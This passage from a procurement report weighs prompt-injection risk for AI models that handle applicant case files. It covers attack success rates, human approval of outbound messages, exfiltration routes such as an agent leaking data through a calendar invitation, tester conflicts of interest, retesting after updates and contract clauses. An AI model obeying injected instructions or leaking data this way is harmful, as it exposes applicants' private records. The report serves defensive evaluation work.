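The difference between success rates of 12% and 8% may matter less than what a hijacked assistant can access. If product A can open only the file for the current case and product B needs access to all 40,000 files, a successful attack exposes one applicant with A but could expose every applicant with B. That difference is far larger than the 1.5-fold difference between the success rates.

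Human approval can also outweigh the difference. Suppose product A can hold every message to an outside address until a case worker approves it, and product B can't. If case workers catch 70% of the malicious messages, attackers succeed on 3.6% of goals with A and 8% with B. If case workers catch fewer than one in three, B is still safer.

Whether case workers catch a third of the malicious messages depends on the approval screen and their workload. A case worker who approves 80 messages a day will probably stop reading them. A hijacked assistant may also make a malicious message sound innocent, so the approval screen should take the recipient and attachments from the mail system, not from the assistant's summary. The office can measure the catch rate by planting harmless test messages among the real ones.

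An approval step covers only some of the routes by which information can leave, and Owiredu-Ashley's agent leaked information through a calendar invitation. The office should therefore restrict every such route, including shared documents and web forms. Tests of the finished arrangement should have these restrictions on, since attackers will look for any route left unrestricted.

The risk also depends on the number of assistants. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If 200 case workers have assistants, and each assistant has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the chance that at least one obeys is 18%. If all the assistants respond alike, the chance is closer to 0.1%, but then all 200 fail together. A limit on how much the assistants can send in an hour would reduce the damage in the second case, though it wouldn't change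 the attack success rate.

### The interests of developers and testing firms

Developers choose which results to advertise. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny singled out its resistance to prompt injection, calling it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Benchmark results at the time supported this. Six weeks later Anthropic, to its credit, published the 90.93% from the stronger attacker, but buyers whose tender closed in August would have had only the earlier, more flattering figures.

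Testing firms also have interests. Gray Swan sells red teaming and protective software, and its competition paper has co-authors from the American and British government institutes and from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, whose models were tested. An auditor would not call this arrangement independent, although the developers' participation gave the researchers access and expertise that outsiders lack, and the published rates were unflattering to several of the companies involved.

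A commercial evaluator has an interest in alarming results if it sells defences, or in reassuring ones if it hopes for repeat business from a developer. Reco, a security vendor, published its own scorecard of Claude models on a page headed "Demo Request". Its findings may still be correct, and one of them fits Franco's results on empty responses. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 got nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. An assistant that returns nothing might be secure but useless to a case worker.

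The procurement office can reduce these conflicts of interest by choosing and paying the tester itself, and by refusing to buy defences from that firm during the contract. It should also require the full record of attempts, so that a second specialist can check a sample of the verdicts, including those on attacks judged to have failed.

### Updates and renewal

A developer can release a new model before a tender is complete. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, about ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. An office that collected figures in September and signed a contract in December might receive a model that nobody had tested for it.

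The office can't repeat the whole tender every ten weeks. At lower cost, it can rerun the stored attacks after every update and bring back the specialists for a few days when the result worsens or the change is large. A new fallback model, a revised filter or an extra tool should trigger the rerun, as a new main model does.

Suppose that in the rerun on the 300 goals, attacks succeed on 15 goals where they used to fail, and fail on three where they used to succeed. If the update had made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, so the office has good evidence that security has worsened. The opposite result would be much weaker evidence that security had improved, because the specialists developed the stored attacks against the old version, and any change to the model may disrupt them without making it more secure.

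When the contract comes up for renewal, the office will also have a year of its own logs. If the logs contain many attacks of a kind that the tender didn't test, the new specification should include that kind. The supplier should also have to pass the current test, because its earlier result covers only the attacks used last year.

### Contract clauses and warning signs

The office could build its contract from these clauses:

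1. The supplier names the main model, any fallback models, the safeguards and the default settings behind every rate it submits, and delivers that configuration.
2. The office and its testers may attack the product in agreed accounts. The supplier doesn't block those accounts or train on the test material.
3. An attack succeeds when the product causes a listed outcome, whichever model produced it. A named third party settles disputes.
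4. Before the product goes into use, attackers achieve no more than a stated number of goals within a stated number of attempts, and the product completes a stated share of ordinary tasks.
5. The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes a model, safeguard, tool or default. It may make urgent security fixes at once if it reports them within two days.
6. The office may keep the old version or switch off the changed feature while it retests, and may leave without penalty if the new version fails.
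7. Only the office can widen the assistant's permissions. New tools and outside connections start switched off.
8. The supplier keeps records of detected attacks, including failed ones, and gives the office access to them.
9. The supplier reports successful attacks on the product within 72 hours, and errors in its published rates within ten days.

Several things in a bid should prompt further questions:

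- a single rate for the whole product, with no attempt budget
- a rate of 0% without the number of goals and attempts (even no broken scenarios out of 110 is compatible with a true share of 2.7%)
- "adaptive" attacks that the tester developed against a different model
- a comparison between results from different editions of a benchmark
- a low attack success rate with no figure for completed tasks or empty responses
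- a combined rate that the supplier calculated by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, without testing them together
- a testing firm that also offers to sell the remedy
- a supplier that won't allow the buyer to run its own attacks
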